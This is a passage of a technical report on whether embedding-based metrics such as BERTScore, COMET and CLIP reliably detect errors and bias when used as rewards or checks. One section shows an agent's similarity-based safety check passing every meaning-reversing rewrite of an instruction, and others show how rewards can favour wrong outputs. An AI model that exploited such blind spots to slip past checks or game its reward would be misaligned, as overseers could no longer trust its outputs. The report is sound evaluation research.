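The system columns give soft pairwise accuracy, which also accounts for how statistically certain each ranking is. In 2025, plain pairwise accuracy was within 0.01 of it for all the metrics shown, so BERTScore ranked about 77% of system pairs as the raters did. Language-model judges led at the system level in both years. The encoder-based scores did no better at that level than chrF, which uses no neural network.

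COMET-22's 2025 result is partly due to its popularity, because developers tune translation systems to metrics like it. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, its figure rose to 0.770, about level with BERTScore's.

For single translations, the 2025 column shows accuracy on pairs of translations of the same source, counting a tie between the raters' scores as a third possible answer. The organisers included two deliberately handicapped metrics for comparison. One scores only the source text, so it gives every translation of it the same score. It was right 19% of the time, which suggests that about 19% of pairs were ties and that picking a winner at random would be right about 40% of the time. The other reads only the translation, so it can't check accuracy against the source, yet it got 49%, only six points less than BERTScore. Much of a metric's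 agreement with raters can therefore come from recognising well-written text.

GPT-4.1 also got 49%, yet a year later Gemini 3.6 Flash was far ahead of the encoders on single translations. The models had improved, but the measure had also changed. The 2026 column gives the correlation, across pairs of translations, between the difference in metric score and the difference in human rating. Large differences affect this correlation most. Accuracy doesn't depend on their size, and is probably lower for a judge that gives many translations the same round number. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. On English–German data from 2024, COMET-22 ranked fourth by Pearson correlation within each source segment and eleventh by accuracy on the same translations.

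The references also affect the results. In the 2025 contest, BERTScore's system-level agreement was 0.148 lower for language pairs with poor references than for those with good ones, while COMET-22's was only 0.043 lower. Professionals translated the 2025 references from scratch. WMT (2026) announced that the 2026 references would be made by correcting machine translations or by generating several translations and selecting one, so the two years' figures are not directly comparable.

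Some developers have already switched to using language models as judges. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report from the company Cohere, states that two strong learned metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, no longer correlate well with human evaluation, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol instead.

### A correlation of 0.93 with every serious error missed

Even a very high correlation with human ratings would not show that a metric detects a wrong dose. Suppose human ratings of ordinary outputs have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 15, and a metric matches these ratings exactly. A share *p* of outputs contain a serious error and should score 10, but the metric gives them 70.

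Because the metric puts these errors exactly at its mean, they add nothing to the covariance. The covariance and the metric's variance are both $225(1-p)$, while the variance of the human ratings is $225(1-p) + 3600p(1-p)$. The correlation is therefore

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+16p}}.$$

The correlation is 0.93 with one serious error in 100 outputs and 0.75 with five. Pairwise accuracy falls even less. An error rated 70 is misranked only against the half of ordinary outputs that deserve less than 70, so the metric still orders about 99% of pairs correctly with one error and 95% with five.

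System-level agreement can be perfect even when a reward model misses serious errors. If every system makes one serious error in 100 outputs, each system's average human rating falls by 0.6 and the ranking stays the same. The errors affect the ranking only if some systems make more of them than others.

A different metric could have the same correlation of 0.93 without missing the serious errors. Random noise of about 6.4 points would make all its scores slightly wrong, but it would still rate the serious errors close to 10. This metric would be much safer for a hospital, but comparing the correlations would not show that.

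Actual metrics have much lower correlations than this. On the 2024 English–German data, COMET-22 had a within-segment correlation of 0.38, which leaves room for both a lot of noise and many missed errors. Errors are also not rare in practice. *Hy-MT3* reports that 56% of 5,000 translations by the previous Hunyuan model contained at least one accuracy problem, though this count comes from Tencent's own automatic judge and includes minor problems.

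The 2025 contest provides a direct test of whether metrics catch naturally occurring failures. Lavie and colleagues defined a translation as catastrophic if a rater gave it less than 10 out of 100, then chose the cut-off for each metric that best identified these translations. They measured success by F1, which is high only if a metric catches most of the catastrophic translations and raises few false alarms. For English to Serbian, where some systems wrote in the Latin script instead of Cyrillic, a second human rater achieved an F1 of 86%, compared with 73% for Claude 4, 50% for BERTScore, 42% for COMET-22 and 17% for chrF.

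These results overstate how well the metrics perform, because the cut-offs were chosen with the answers known. They also show an advantage of encoders over character overlap that does not appear in the overall rankings. But the raters did not always agree on what was catastrophic. For English to Russian, the second rater scored only 13% and BERTScore 10%, so a low score there is little evidence of a weak metric. A translation in the wrong script is also a much larger fault than one wrong number, the kind of error a later section tests with controlled edits.

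### Similar outputs, long texts and unfamiliar subjects

Agreement also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. Suppose a metric equals true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 6 points. If quality has a standard deviation of 15, as it might across many systems, the metric's correlation with quality is 0.93, and with normally distributed scores it orders 88% of pairs correctly. If the outputs are similar in quality, with a standard deviation of 3, the correlation falls to 0.45 and the metric orders 65% of pairs correctly.

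People have the same difficulty. The Tencent team asked ten annotators to score 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each source text. Experts then revised the scores, and the averages of the revised scores became the standard. On average, each annotator agreed with this standard on only 54.7% of pairs, even though it was derived from the annotators' own scores. Tencent's language-model judge agreed on 59.9%. The ten annotators' scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, so a study with one rating per output can hardly show that a metric detects small differences.

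The evidence on long texts is less direct. In the 2025 contest, learned metrics fell behind chrF and BERTScore. Lavie and colleagues mention the paragraph-like segments and deliberately difficult sources as possible reasons, but they tested neither. One entry, SEGALE-QE, split the paragraphs into sentences, aligned them with the source and averaged the sentence scores. On single segments it reached 0.509, slightly below the 0.524 of a related metric without this procedure, so scoring shorter pieces did not clearly solve the problem.

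*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) compares other metrics with simple word overlap on a specialised subject, using 120 short hotel advertisements that a language model had written from longer descriptions. Around 20 people judged each advertisement, and the researchers correlated each metric with the share of people who found an error. The share of words in common with the description had a rank correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.57 for BERTScore and only 0.12 for LaBSE, an encoder that produces one vector per text. With 120 examples, the gap between 0.63 and 0.57 could easily be chance, but 0.12 is clearly worse. The researchers explain that both texts concern the same hotel, so their similarity stays high and barely reflects small unsupported details. A newer model trained to decide whether one text follows from another did best, at 0.67.

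Informal language also causes problems. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), a COMET metric and a language-model judge disagreed in 21–50% of cases for conversations and social media, but in only about 10% for how-to guides and other formal web text. This experiment compared two automatic scores, so it doesn't establish which was right. However, the researchers noticed that COMET gave lower scores to better translations because they were informal, and that some of the references were rather formal.

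Suitable training can make an encoder competitive again. *SSA-COMET* (2025) presents a version of COMET for under-resourced African languages. The metric's rank correlation with human ratings was similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, its Pearson correlation was 0.023 higher, and it was much cheaper to run.

### Ranking one model's outputs

A reward has to rank several outputs of one model for the same prompt, so the system-level results are of little use in choosing a reward. The results for single translations are more relevant, but they also come from comparing different translation systems. Samples from one model probably differ less in quality than outputs from different systems, which would make them harder to rank.

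Lavie and colleagues estimate that the average BERTScores of two systems must differ by at least 0.014 for an 80% chance that raters would find a significant difference between them. This threshold applies to averages over a whole test set, whereas GRPO acts on much smaller gaps between single outputs.

The metric with a correlation of 0.93 would seriously harm training. If one output in 100 has a serious error, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one such output. Suppose the bad output deserves 10 but receives 70, and the other seven have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 15. The bad output gets an advantage of 0 when it should get about −2.2, so training does nothing to discourage it. The effect could be worse on a difficult prompt. If the other seven all deserve and receive 60, the bad output has the highest reward in the group and gets an advantage of +2.65.

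As training makes such errors more common, the correlation measured before training no longer holds. By the formula above, it would fall from 0.93 to 0.45 once a quarter of the outputs contained a serious error.

A more useful validation would have several people check the policy's own outputs for serious errors, then count how often the metric ranks a bad output above a good one. WMT moved closer to this in 2026 by adding a task in which metrics classify translations as error-free or not. The translations still come from many systems, but a metric can't do well on this task by ranking ordinary outputs correctly and giving bad ones an average score.

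## What controlled edits reveal

A metric can agree closely with human ratings and still miss every serious error, so researchers also test for errors directly. They take a correct text, make one small change that makes it false, and score both versions. Since the texts differ only in the error, any fall in the score must come from it. The method needs people only to check that the edit changed the meaning, and it can produce thousands of examples of an error that rarely appears in ordinary outputs. It also works on captions paired with images, and on instructions paired with recordings of an agent's actions.

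Studies differ in what they count as a pass. Some require only that the score falls, some expect a large fall, and others require the false text to score below a correct paraphrase. In the earlier calculation, a wrong number lowered the near copy's score, but the near copy still scored higher than the correct paraphrase.

### Near copies against paraphrases

Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, used German-to-English machine translations in which annotators had marked the errors. Each translation came with a version that a person had corrected and an independent human translation. The errors were natural rather than planted, but the corrected version serves as the error-free text that a controlled edit would start from.

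With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore scored the corrected version higher than the faulty one in 97–100% of cases, depending on the type of error. The researchers then used the corrected version as the reference and tested whether BERTScore scored the independent translation, which was correct but worded differently, higher than the faulty output, which shared most of its words with the reference. Accuracy fell to 44–50% for six of the seven error types, including missing words and wrong word choices. It was 73% for untranslated words, presumably because they stand out in an English sentence.

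BERTScore penalised the errors, but it often penalised a change of style more. BLEU did far worse, reaching less than 50% in the easy arrangement and less than 13% in the hard one.

On a smaller set of German sentences, each chosen for a particular linguistic difficulty, BERTScore gave the good translation the higher score in 75.5% of cases, compared with 36.2% for BLEU. BERTScore ranked the translations correctly every time for ambiguous words, where a mistake usually puts a plainly wrong content word into the translation. For function words it did so only 43% of the time. In one function-word item, the reference is "You're crazy, aren't you?" and a faulty translation is "You're crazy, or?" Some categories contained very few sentences, so these percentages are rough.

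Hanna and Bojar also controlled the number of errors, using essays by learners of English that several annotators had corrected independently. Compared with the fully corrected version, leaving one error in a sentence lowered its average BERTScore by 0.009, leaving three lowered it by 0.019, and leaving five lowered it by 0.009. The experiment shows that errors lower the score, but not that more errors lower it further. The researchers conclude that worse sentences get lower scores, because the average fell from 0.841 with one error to 0.812 with five. But the average for the fully corrected versions of the same sentences fell just as much, from 0.850 to 0.821, because the annotators corrected sentences with many errors in more varied ways, which made them harder to match.

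### Truncation, position and negation

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged human-written texts in many ways and by varying amounts. They applied the mildest rule, under which a metric failed if its average score did not fall steadily as the damage increased. Most metrics passed most tests.

BERTScore failed to detect the damage when the researchers cut off the ends of news summaries. Recall fell, as it should, but precision rose and F1 did not drop. The researchers suspect that different summaries of one article are most alike at the beginning, so a truncated summary matches the references better than the full one did. On short translations, where the output and the reference were nearly identical, every metric detected the cut.

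They recommend reporting recall alongside F1 or giving it more weight. But BERTScore's recall was among the scores that failed another test, in which the output was a copy of the source document. Training a policy on recall alone would do little to encourage brevity.

The position of an error can matter even more than its size. MAUVE, a metric for open-ended writing, rates a whole set of generated texts by comparing their embeddings with those of texts by people. It takes each text's embedding from the last token. He and colleagues damaged ten consecutive tokens in paragraphs of about 256 tokens, either by replacing them with random ones or by shuffling them. The table shows how much MAUVE fell with embeddings from two different models:

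| Damage | GPT-2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens at the start | 1.3% | 96.1% |
| Random tokens in the middle | 6.5% | 89.7% |
| Random tokens at the end | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| Shuffled tokens at the start | 4.7% | 64.7% |
| Shuffled tokens in the middle | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| Shuffled tokens at the end | 97.9% | 75.0% |

The metric's default encoder was GPT-2. Its attention, the mechanism by which a token's embedding draws on other tokens, falls mostly on the tokens just before, so the last embedding contains little about the opening of the paragraph. RoBERTa's attention reaches particular tokens anywhere in the text. The metric's formula was the same with both encoders, so its insensitivity to the opening came entirely from the choice of encoder. Neither version detected the change when the researchers put sentences in the wrong order.

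Scores based on a model's own probabilities had a different weakness. When the researchers strung together common four-word phrases at random, GPT-2 assigned the result a far higher probability than real paragraphs. The study also found that these scores favour text from the scoring model's own family.

Whether a metric passes a negation test depends heavily on the pass rule. In *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*, Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022) negated sentences in news articles and scored the results against the originals. The average score was 0.65 for NUBIA and 0.77 for BLEURT, which both had extra training for grading text, and between 0.81 and 0.86 for BERTScore, two other encoder-based metrics and BLEU. Koch et al. expected a sharp drop and concluded that no metric handled negation properly. He et al. also tested negation but do not list it among the blind spots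 they found. The two results are compatible because a fall from about 1 to 0.85 satisfies a rule that only requires the score to fall.

It is hard to tell from this experiment whether 0.85 is too high, because Koch and colleagues collected no human ratings of the negated texts and scored no correct paraphrases for comparison. Their negation tool was also experimental and may have negated only part of a long sentence. The comparison with BLEU is more informative. BLEU counts matching words without measuring meaning, yet it fell about as much as BERTScore did. BERTScore may therefore have fallen because of the extra words rather than the reversed meaning.

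NUBIA and BLEURT reacted most to negation, but they still gave more than 0.4 to texts whose words were in random order, and BLEURT gave 0.76 to texts that repeated one phrase. Training a metric for grading evidently doesn't make it sensitive to every kind of damage. In *On the Blind Spots*, a metric can pass the tests by penalising any change to a text. BLEU passed every translation test there, although it agrees less well with human ratings than the newer metrics do.

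### Wrong numbers

*FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how similarly a real encoder represents two different numbers, which the earlier calculations did not show. Compared with "Revenue increased by 4%", the sentence "Revenue increased by 40%" gets a BERTScore of 0.976. The version with 3.56% gets a lower score, 0.964, even though 3.56% is much closer to 4%.

The researchers blame the way encoders split text into tokens. "4" and "40" are single tokens that match each other well, while "3.56" splits into three. By their count, the sentences with 4% and 40% have six tokens each. A score of 0.976 means that the six matches together lost about 0.14, so the match for the number was probably 0.86 or higher. A correct rewording would have to score above 0.976 to beat the sentence with the tenfold error.

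The full test used 9,227 sentences from financial news, company filings and social media, usually with nine altered versions of each, every one with a single number changed. A language model discarded implausible versions. BERTScore passed if the version whose number was closest to the original scored higher than the version whose number was furthest from it. It passed 92% of the time with random changes and 83% with changes that followed set rules, such as adding a zero or a decimal. An encoder with further training on financial text did no better.

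BERTScore responds to numbers within a single sentence, but Huang and colleagues stress a harder test. They changed a number in each of two unrelated sentences and checked whether the smaller change produced the higher score. BERTScore was right 67% of the time with random changes but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, with rule-based ones.

That result is probably weaker evidence about numbers than it seems. Because BERTScore averages over tokens, an error lowers the score more in a short sentence than in a long one, whatever the error's size. The researchers also measured size by subtraction, so a change from 1,000 to 1,100 counts as larger than one from 2 to 20. Their rules include conversions that keep the meaning, such as one week to seven days. A reward is used to compare outputs for the same prompt, so the comparison within one sentence is more relevant to training.

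*FinNuE* still tests only whether metrics reflect how far off a number is. If the correct dose is 15 milligrams, 16 is closer than 50, but a translation that contains either is wrong. *FinNuE* also includes no paraphrases, so it can't show whether a wrong figure outscores a correct rewording. Learned metrics also have trouble with such errors. Researchers found COMET's weakness on numbers and names by selecting the translations it scored highest.

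### Swapped roles and reversed claims

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) builds a test around the strictest rule, for encoders that give each sentence a single vector. Its program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes the graph, and generates a new sentence from it. For example, it can turn "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". The method keeps a new sentence only if a separate model classifies it with high confidence as contradicting the original. Each test item consists of the original, a correct paraphrase and the false version.

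The researchers ran 29 encoders on about 13,000 items. They counted an encoder as fooled if the false version was at least as similar to the original as the paraphrase was:

| Edit | Share of cases in which it fooled an encoder |
|---|---|
| Replacing a word with its opposite | 30.96% |
| Negating a word | 29.17% |
| Swapping two roles | 20.84% |
| Removing a detail | 10.33% |
| Replacing a word with a broader term | 8.69% |

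Two annotators checked 200 of the false sentences and found that 98–100% had changed in meaning. They also judged about 34–45% of the sentences to be less fluent than the originals. An encoder might be partly reacting to clumsy writing, so it could miss fluent errors from a capable language model more often than the table suggests.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested eight general-purpose encoders that did well on standard benchmarks. A program negated one sentence in each pair that people had rated as nearly equivalent. On average, the encoders placed a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its own negation 77% of the time, with a range from 73% to 84%. For pairs rated as only roughly equivalent, the negation was closer about half the time.

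For a search engine, this may be what users want, since "The horse is not white" and "The horse is white" are about the same thing. Cao argues that the encoders do contain information about negation but give most weight to topic. To test this, he left the encoders unchanged and reweighted their dimensions. The cosine is a sum of one contribution per dimension. For a sentence *T*, its paraphrase *P* and its negation *N*, let $v^k$ be dimension *k*'s contribution to cos(*T*, *P*) minus its contribution to cos(*T*, *N*). Averaging over training examples and rescaling so that the largest average is 1 gives $\bar v^k$, and the weight of the dimension is

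$$w^k = \frac{e^{a\bar v^k}}{\sum_i e^{a\bar v^i}},$$

where *a* controls how strongly the weights favour dimensions that register negation.

Average accuracy rose from 77% to 82%, but the correlation between the encoders' similarity scores and human ratings fell slightly, from 0.866 to 0.857. Someone who chose between the two versions by their agreement with human ratings would have picked the one that handles negation worse.

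Reweighting helped more on a harder test, in which the encoder has to pick the paraphrase out of three candidates. The test combines negations with opposites, so that a double reversal restores the original meaning. The eight encoders' average score rose from 59% to 75% after Cao fitted the weights on 1,000 examples. Size did not guarantee success, since two encoders built on language models with seven billion parameters scored 82% and 59%. Newer encoders may do better, but these results suggest testing each one separately.

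### Is it the meaning or the wording?

A serious objection to tests of this kind is that negating a sentence usually changes only a word or two, while a good paraphrase changes most of the words. If the negated sentence scores higher than the paraphrase, the encoder may have detected the reversal in meaning but given more weight to the difference in wording.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) separates the two effects. Frias measured overlap as the number of words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. In his collection of short instructions, natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, while full restatements had only about 0.06. He therefore had a language model write four variants of each original: an agreement and a reversal in similar wording, and one of each in different wording. Ten originals for each of two tasks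 gave 80 pairs. He balanced the overlap before running any encoder.

He reports the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen agreement gets a higher similarity than a randomly chosen reversal, with ties counting half. An encoder that always ranks agreements higher scores 1, guessing gives 0.5, and an encoder that always ranks reversals higher scores 0. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

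| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Reversals in similar wording against agreements in different wording | 0.000 in 13 of 18 cases, at most 0.040 in the rest |
| Reversals against agreements with equal overlap, all nine encoder configurations | 0.440–0.815 |
| Complete reversals against paraphrases, both with an overlap of about 0.72, best two configurations | 0.79–0.90 |

The 18 cases are nine encoder configurations on two tasks. In the natural comparison, every configuration appears to do worse than chance. When overlap is equal, most separate agreement from reversal better than chance, with a median of about 0.73. The two strongest do so fairly well, and one of these, mxbai, also came first among the eight encoders in Cao's simpler negation test.

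The objection also applied to Frias's own work. He had briefly treated it as a main finding that restating an instruction moves its embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as reversing it, which held in all 180 comparisons. A review of his claims showed that the comparison had not separated the effect of overlap from that of meaning. With overlap held constant, reversing the instruction moved the embedding further than restating it in 29 of 36 comparisons.

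Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger dataset. They took paraphrases from PAWS, which share most of their words with the originals (an average word similarity of 0.9), and freer ones written by ChatGPT (0.4). On a scale that combines AUROC with the share of items ranked correctly, 27 of the 29 encoders scored at least 0.85 on PAWS, but only two scored above 0.70 on the freer paraphrases. LaBSE fell from 0.97, the best result on PAWS, to 0.54. The two sources also contain different sentences, so word overlap may not explain the whole difference, although the false versions in both sets came from the same five kinds of edit. Hanna and Bojar saw a similar effect with BERTScore when they switched references.

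The claim that encoders can't represent negation is too strong. In this report's terms, the natural comparison mixes insensitivity to the error with a bias towards familiar wording, and the bias causes much of the failure. Matching the overlap in wording removes the bias, and some encoders then prove moderately sensitive to negation, while others show no sensitivity.

The equal-overlap results are the better guide to training when all the outputs in a GRPO group use nearly the same words, while the natural comparison applies when the group mixes near copies of the reference with free paraphrases.

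### A similarity check in use

Frias also examined software that relies on such scores. One agent system had a safety check that compared a rewritten instruction with the original and raised an alarm if their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. He tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it raised no alarms. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and its similarity to the original was 0.961.

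All 56 changed instructions had similarities of at least 0.832, too high for the check to flag any of them. It also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites. A better threshold would hardly have helped. Even when Frias chose the threshold with the answers known, the average of the share of changed instructions caught and the share of faithful ones accepted never exceeded 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

The AUROC for negation was about 0.44, slightly below chance, and other edits scored lower. For changed quantities and units, it was 0.160 in one set of texts and 0.067 in the other, so the instruction with a wrong quantity scored as closer to the original than a faithful rewrite did in 84–93% of comparisons. Weakening "must" to "should" gave 0.000 and 0.125. These edits replaced a single word or number, whereas the faithful rewrites changed much more of the wording.

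Widely used software packages have similar thresholds built in. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for applications based on language models, includes a grader that accepts an answer if its similarity to the reference is at least 0.8. On Frias's texts, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. If the grader were used as a pass-or-fail reward, each of those wrong answers would be rewarded. Another toolkit, LangChain, includes a filter intended to remove redundant documents. In 20–90% of cases, it discarded the document that disagreed. Frias read the test suites of four such components and found no test case in which two texts shared their wording but differed in meaning.

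He then tried the obvious repairs on the safety check. Replacing the encoder with mxbai left it at chance. Adjusting for word overlap gave 0.750 on the texts at hand but only 0.533 on texts from a separate writing session. A model trained to recognise contradictions fell from an AUROC of 0.831 to 0.533. The relation between wording and meaning differed between the two sets of texts, so a correction fitted to one did not work on the other.

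These results come from one author, and only one person labelled the texts. The overlap experiment has 10 pairs in each of its four cells per task, so even the best result, 0.900, has a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.00. A single language model wrote all the texts as short software or clinical instructions, and the "separate" author was another session of a model, not an independent person. The set used to test the repairs had only 10 faithful rewrites, and the interval for the contradiction model runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so a modest benefit is possible. The finding that the check caught none of the 56 changes is more secure, because none of the similarities came near the threshold. But it concerns one system, and Frias doesn't claim to know how common such checks are.

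Frias found that the best threshold differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording, so no single threshold suited both. A GRPO reward avoids this part of the problem because it has no threshold and only has to put outputs for the same prompt in the right order. But the order was wrong for the changed quantities.

### Pictures and captions

With image-text encoders, the picture takes the place of the reference, and researchers edit the caption. Winoground (Thrush et al., 2022) tests whether an encoder can match two pictures to two captions that contain the same words in a different order, so differences in vocabulary can't explain a failure. ARO (Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) tests whether an encoder can detect swapped objects, swapped attributes or changed word order in a caption. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang et al., 2026) reports that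 benchmarks of this kind often find that encoders treat a caption like an unordered bag of words.

Edited captions can instead make a test too easy. If the false caption is ungrammatical or absurd, a model can reject it without using the image. Hsieh and colleagues created SugarCrepe in 2023 because earlier benchmarks had this flaw, and used a language model to write natural-sounding false captions. A model may therefore score well on the older tests by detecting odd sentences, much as a translation metric can agree with raters by detecting fluent writing.

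NegBench, by Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), tests negation with image searches and multiple-choice questions about captions. Alshehri and colleagues report that ordinary similarity scoring chose the right caption only 27.2% of the time in one part of the benchmark.

They then looked for the cause in a common version of CLIP, using photographs with known contents. For a query such as "an umbrella", CLIP scored a photograph with the object above one without it 88% of the time. For a query such as "no umbrella", it should have done the reverse, but did so only 11% of the time. It ranked the photographs almost identically for the two queries (rank correlation 0.94). An agent whose reward was CLIP's similarity to "a table with no cup" would probably get more reward by leaving the cup on the table.

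To find out whether the embedding registers the "no" at all, the researchers split the query's embedding **t** into two parts. One part, $\mathbf{t}_{\text{span}}$, points along the embedding of the plain phrase "an umbrella", and the remainder, $\mathbf{t}_{\perp}$, is at right angles to it. For an image embedding **v**, the score then splits in the same way:

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t} = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}_{\text{span}} + \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}_{\perp}.$$

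The part along "an umbrella" gives higher scores to photographs with umbrellas, so any effect of the negation must come from the remainder. Used alone, the remainder ranked photographs without the object higher 68% of the time, well above chance. In the normal score, the remainder varies too little between photographs to outweigh the other part. When the researchers, who describe negation as "encoded but not executed", multiplied the remainder by increasingly large factors, the share of correct rankings rose from 12% to about 66%.

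With two objects, the first part points along a nearly equal mixture of both plain phrases, and the score is close to the average of the two separate similarities. Changing "and" to "or" hardly affects the ranking. A photograph with a very prominent umbrella and no dog can therefore score well for "an umbrella and a dog". Photographs with both objects had the highest average score for only 60% of the object pairs tested.

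Alshehri and colleagues argue that further training of the encoder addresses the wrong problem. They tested five versions of CLIP with extra training on negation or sentence structure, and these ranked only 9–19% of photographs correctly for "no umbrella". Scoring the photographs for "an umbrella" and reversing the order got 88.7% right. But five failures don't show that no training could work, and some of the researchers' own results suggest that the encoder is also at fault. The remainder was right only 68% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the reversed ranking. For "neither an umbrella nor a dog", it was right only 17% of the time, so amplifying it would favour photographs that contain both.

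## Which outputs are favoured at equal quality

A score can also rank outputs wrongly when none of them contains an error. Researchers test for this with audits, which compare the scores of two versions of an output that differ in one attribute, such as a person's gender or the length of an answer. Unlike in controlled edits, the change doesn't affect quality, so a consistent difference in scores is bias.

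The difficulty is showing that two outputs are equally good. If the reference says that "the clerk" needed a desk, "she" and "he" are equally faithful to it. Equal quality is harder to show for a long answer and a short one, because readers may have good reasons to prefer one. Some audits therefore compare answers that match on something checkable, such as correctness. Others ask people which version they prefer and use their choice as the standard.

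### Gender, race and other social attributes

*BERTScore is Unfair* (Sun and colleagues, 2022) audited five traditional metrics, which count shared words or characters, and five metrics built on pretrained models. Its gender test used 396 sentence pairs from WinoBias, a dataset for testing whether software can identify whom a pronoun refers to. The sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun, which fits an occupational stereotype in one and contradicts it in the other. Each pair was compared with a neutral reference that replaced the pronoun with the noun it stands for, such as "The carpenter made a desk for the clerk because the clerk needed a desk". On a scale from 0 to 100, BERTScore gave 70 to the version with "she needed a desk" and 39 to the version with "he".

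For the other attributes, they took pairs from CrowS-Pairs, a crowdsourced collection of sentences that express or contradict a stereotype. The pairs covered race (179), socioeconomic status (130), religion (105), age (71) and physical appearance (62). They wrote the references by rule. If an identity word was an adjective, they deleted it, so "old people" became "people". Otherwise they substituted a neutral word ("people" for "babies") or a vaguer phrase ("because of him" for "because he was so tall").

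They then rescaled each metric so that its lowest score in a dataset became 0 and its highest became 100, and averaged the absolute difference over the *N* pairs:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\hat S_{i,1}-\hat S_{i,2}\right|.$$

The table shows three of the traditional metrics, then the five that use pretrained models. MoverScore compares token embeddings, as BERTScore does. PRISM uses the probabilities of a model trained to paraphrase.

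| Metric | Race | Gender | Religion | Appearance | Age | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 2.35 | 2.79 |
| METEOR | 2.79 | 1.08 | 4.08 | 3.41 | 6.03 | 5.46 |
| chrF | 1.89 | 1.23 | 1.44 | 1.57 | 3.43 | 3.46 |
| BERTScore | 2.59 | 6.99 | 4.63 | 7.94 | 8.23 | 7.40 |
| MoverScore | 3.35 | 13.24 | 9.67 | 4.94 | 7.24 | 8.59 |
| BLEURT | 4.00 | 27.08 | 16.18 | 7.98 | 15.07 | 14.60 |
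| PRISM | 1.97 | 7.13 | 6.79 | 7.48 | 6.69 | 4.85 |
| BARTScore | 1.67 | 9.47 | 4.70 | 6.38 | 3.83 | 3.47 |

The contrast is clearest for gender, where every metric with a pretrained model shows a difference of about 7 points or more and no traditional metric exceeds 1.23. BLEU is nearly unbiased here only because it ignores meaning. Neither "he" nor "she" occurs in the reference, so each counts as one missing word. In one example, MoverScore matched "she" to "nurse" but "he" only to "the", so an association learned in pretraining directly affected the score.

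The evidence is weaker for the other attributes. METEOR has a larger difference for race than three of the five newer metrics. The traditional metrics have learned no stereotypes from text, yet some of their scores differ by several points for age and socioeconomic status, where the edits changed more of the wording. These wording changes probably also explain part of the newer metrics' difference on those two attributes.

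The formula also leaves out which version scored higher, so it counts random score differences from a changed word as bias. Sun and colleagues also calculated how much higher the stereotyped version scored on average. By that measure, the gender figure falls from 6.99 to 4.43 for BERTScore, from 27.08 to 7.92 for BLEURT and from 13.24 to 1.67 for MoverScore, compared with at most 0.21 for the traditional metrics. The preference for stereotypes is real but much smaller than the figures in the table. Sun and colleagues defend the absolute difference, arguing that a metric which favours the stereotype in half the pairs and contradicts it in the other half still treats individual sentences unfairly.

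Their argument matters more when the metric is used as a reward. Suppose a policy translates from a language whose pronouns have no gender, and writes "he" in two of four otherwise identical outputs and "she" in the other two. GRPO gives the two higher-scoring outputs an advantage of +1 and the other two −1, however small the gap in score. The policy would gradually settle on one pronoun for each kind of sentence, even though nothing in the source supports the choice.

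### The same encoder in different metrics

Sun and colleagues also asked whether the bias comes mainly from the pretrained model or from the way a metric uses it. With the same encoder, BERT-base, the average bias over the six attributes was 5.98 for BERTScore, 7.59 for MoverScore and 15.16 for BLEURT. Across five different encoders, BERTScore's average stayed between 5.13 and 6.30. They conclude that the metric's design matters more than the choice of model, and suspect that BLEURT picked up more bias from the human ratings used to train it.

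The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, though. BLEURT was also trained on artificial sentence pairs, and a metric that has learned to predict ratings may react more strongly to any changed word. The averages also hide large differences in the gender figures between encoders. BERTScore's gender figure was 3.75 with RoBERTa-base and 8.73 with BERT-base, and BARTScore's was 3.67 with the smaller BART and 9.47 with the larger one.

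BARTScore's gender bias depended heavily on the direction of the calculation. With the larger BART, the gender bias figure was 14.17 for the probability of the output given the reference, and 3.69 for the probability of the reference given the output. The researchers recommend the second direction, although its correlation with human ratings of translations is slightly lower than that of the usual average of both directions (0.744 versus 0.763).

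Nobody appears to have repeated this audit on current encoders. The closest later work concerns gender in metrics that score a translation without a reference. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) compares their error rates for feminine and masculine versions of the same text in eight languages, and reports disparities. *FairQE* (2026) tests a correction for one of these metrics, COMETKiwi, by comparing gender-flipped versions of a translation. When the source states the person's gender, the correction raised accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, from about 71% to about 90%.

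### Text by the scorer's relatives

Some scores favour text from particular models. He and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of BART and two sizes of T5, another text-to-text model, to summarise news articles. Each of the four wrote summaries and also scored everyone's summaries, using the version of BARTScore that averages the log probability of a summary given the article. Each column of the table shows one scorer's results, and scores closer to zero are better:

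| Summaries written by | Scored by BART-base | Scored by BART-large | Scored by T5-small | Scored by T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | −0.270 | −0.357 | −0.359 | −0.335 |
| BART-large | −0.361 | −0.278 | −0.397 | −0.344 |
| T5-small | −0.367 | −0.390 | −0.227 | −0.331 |
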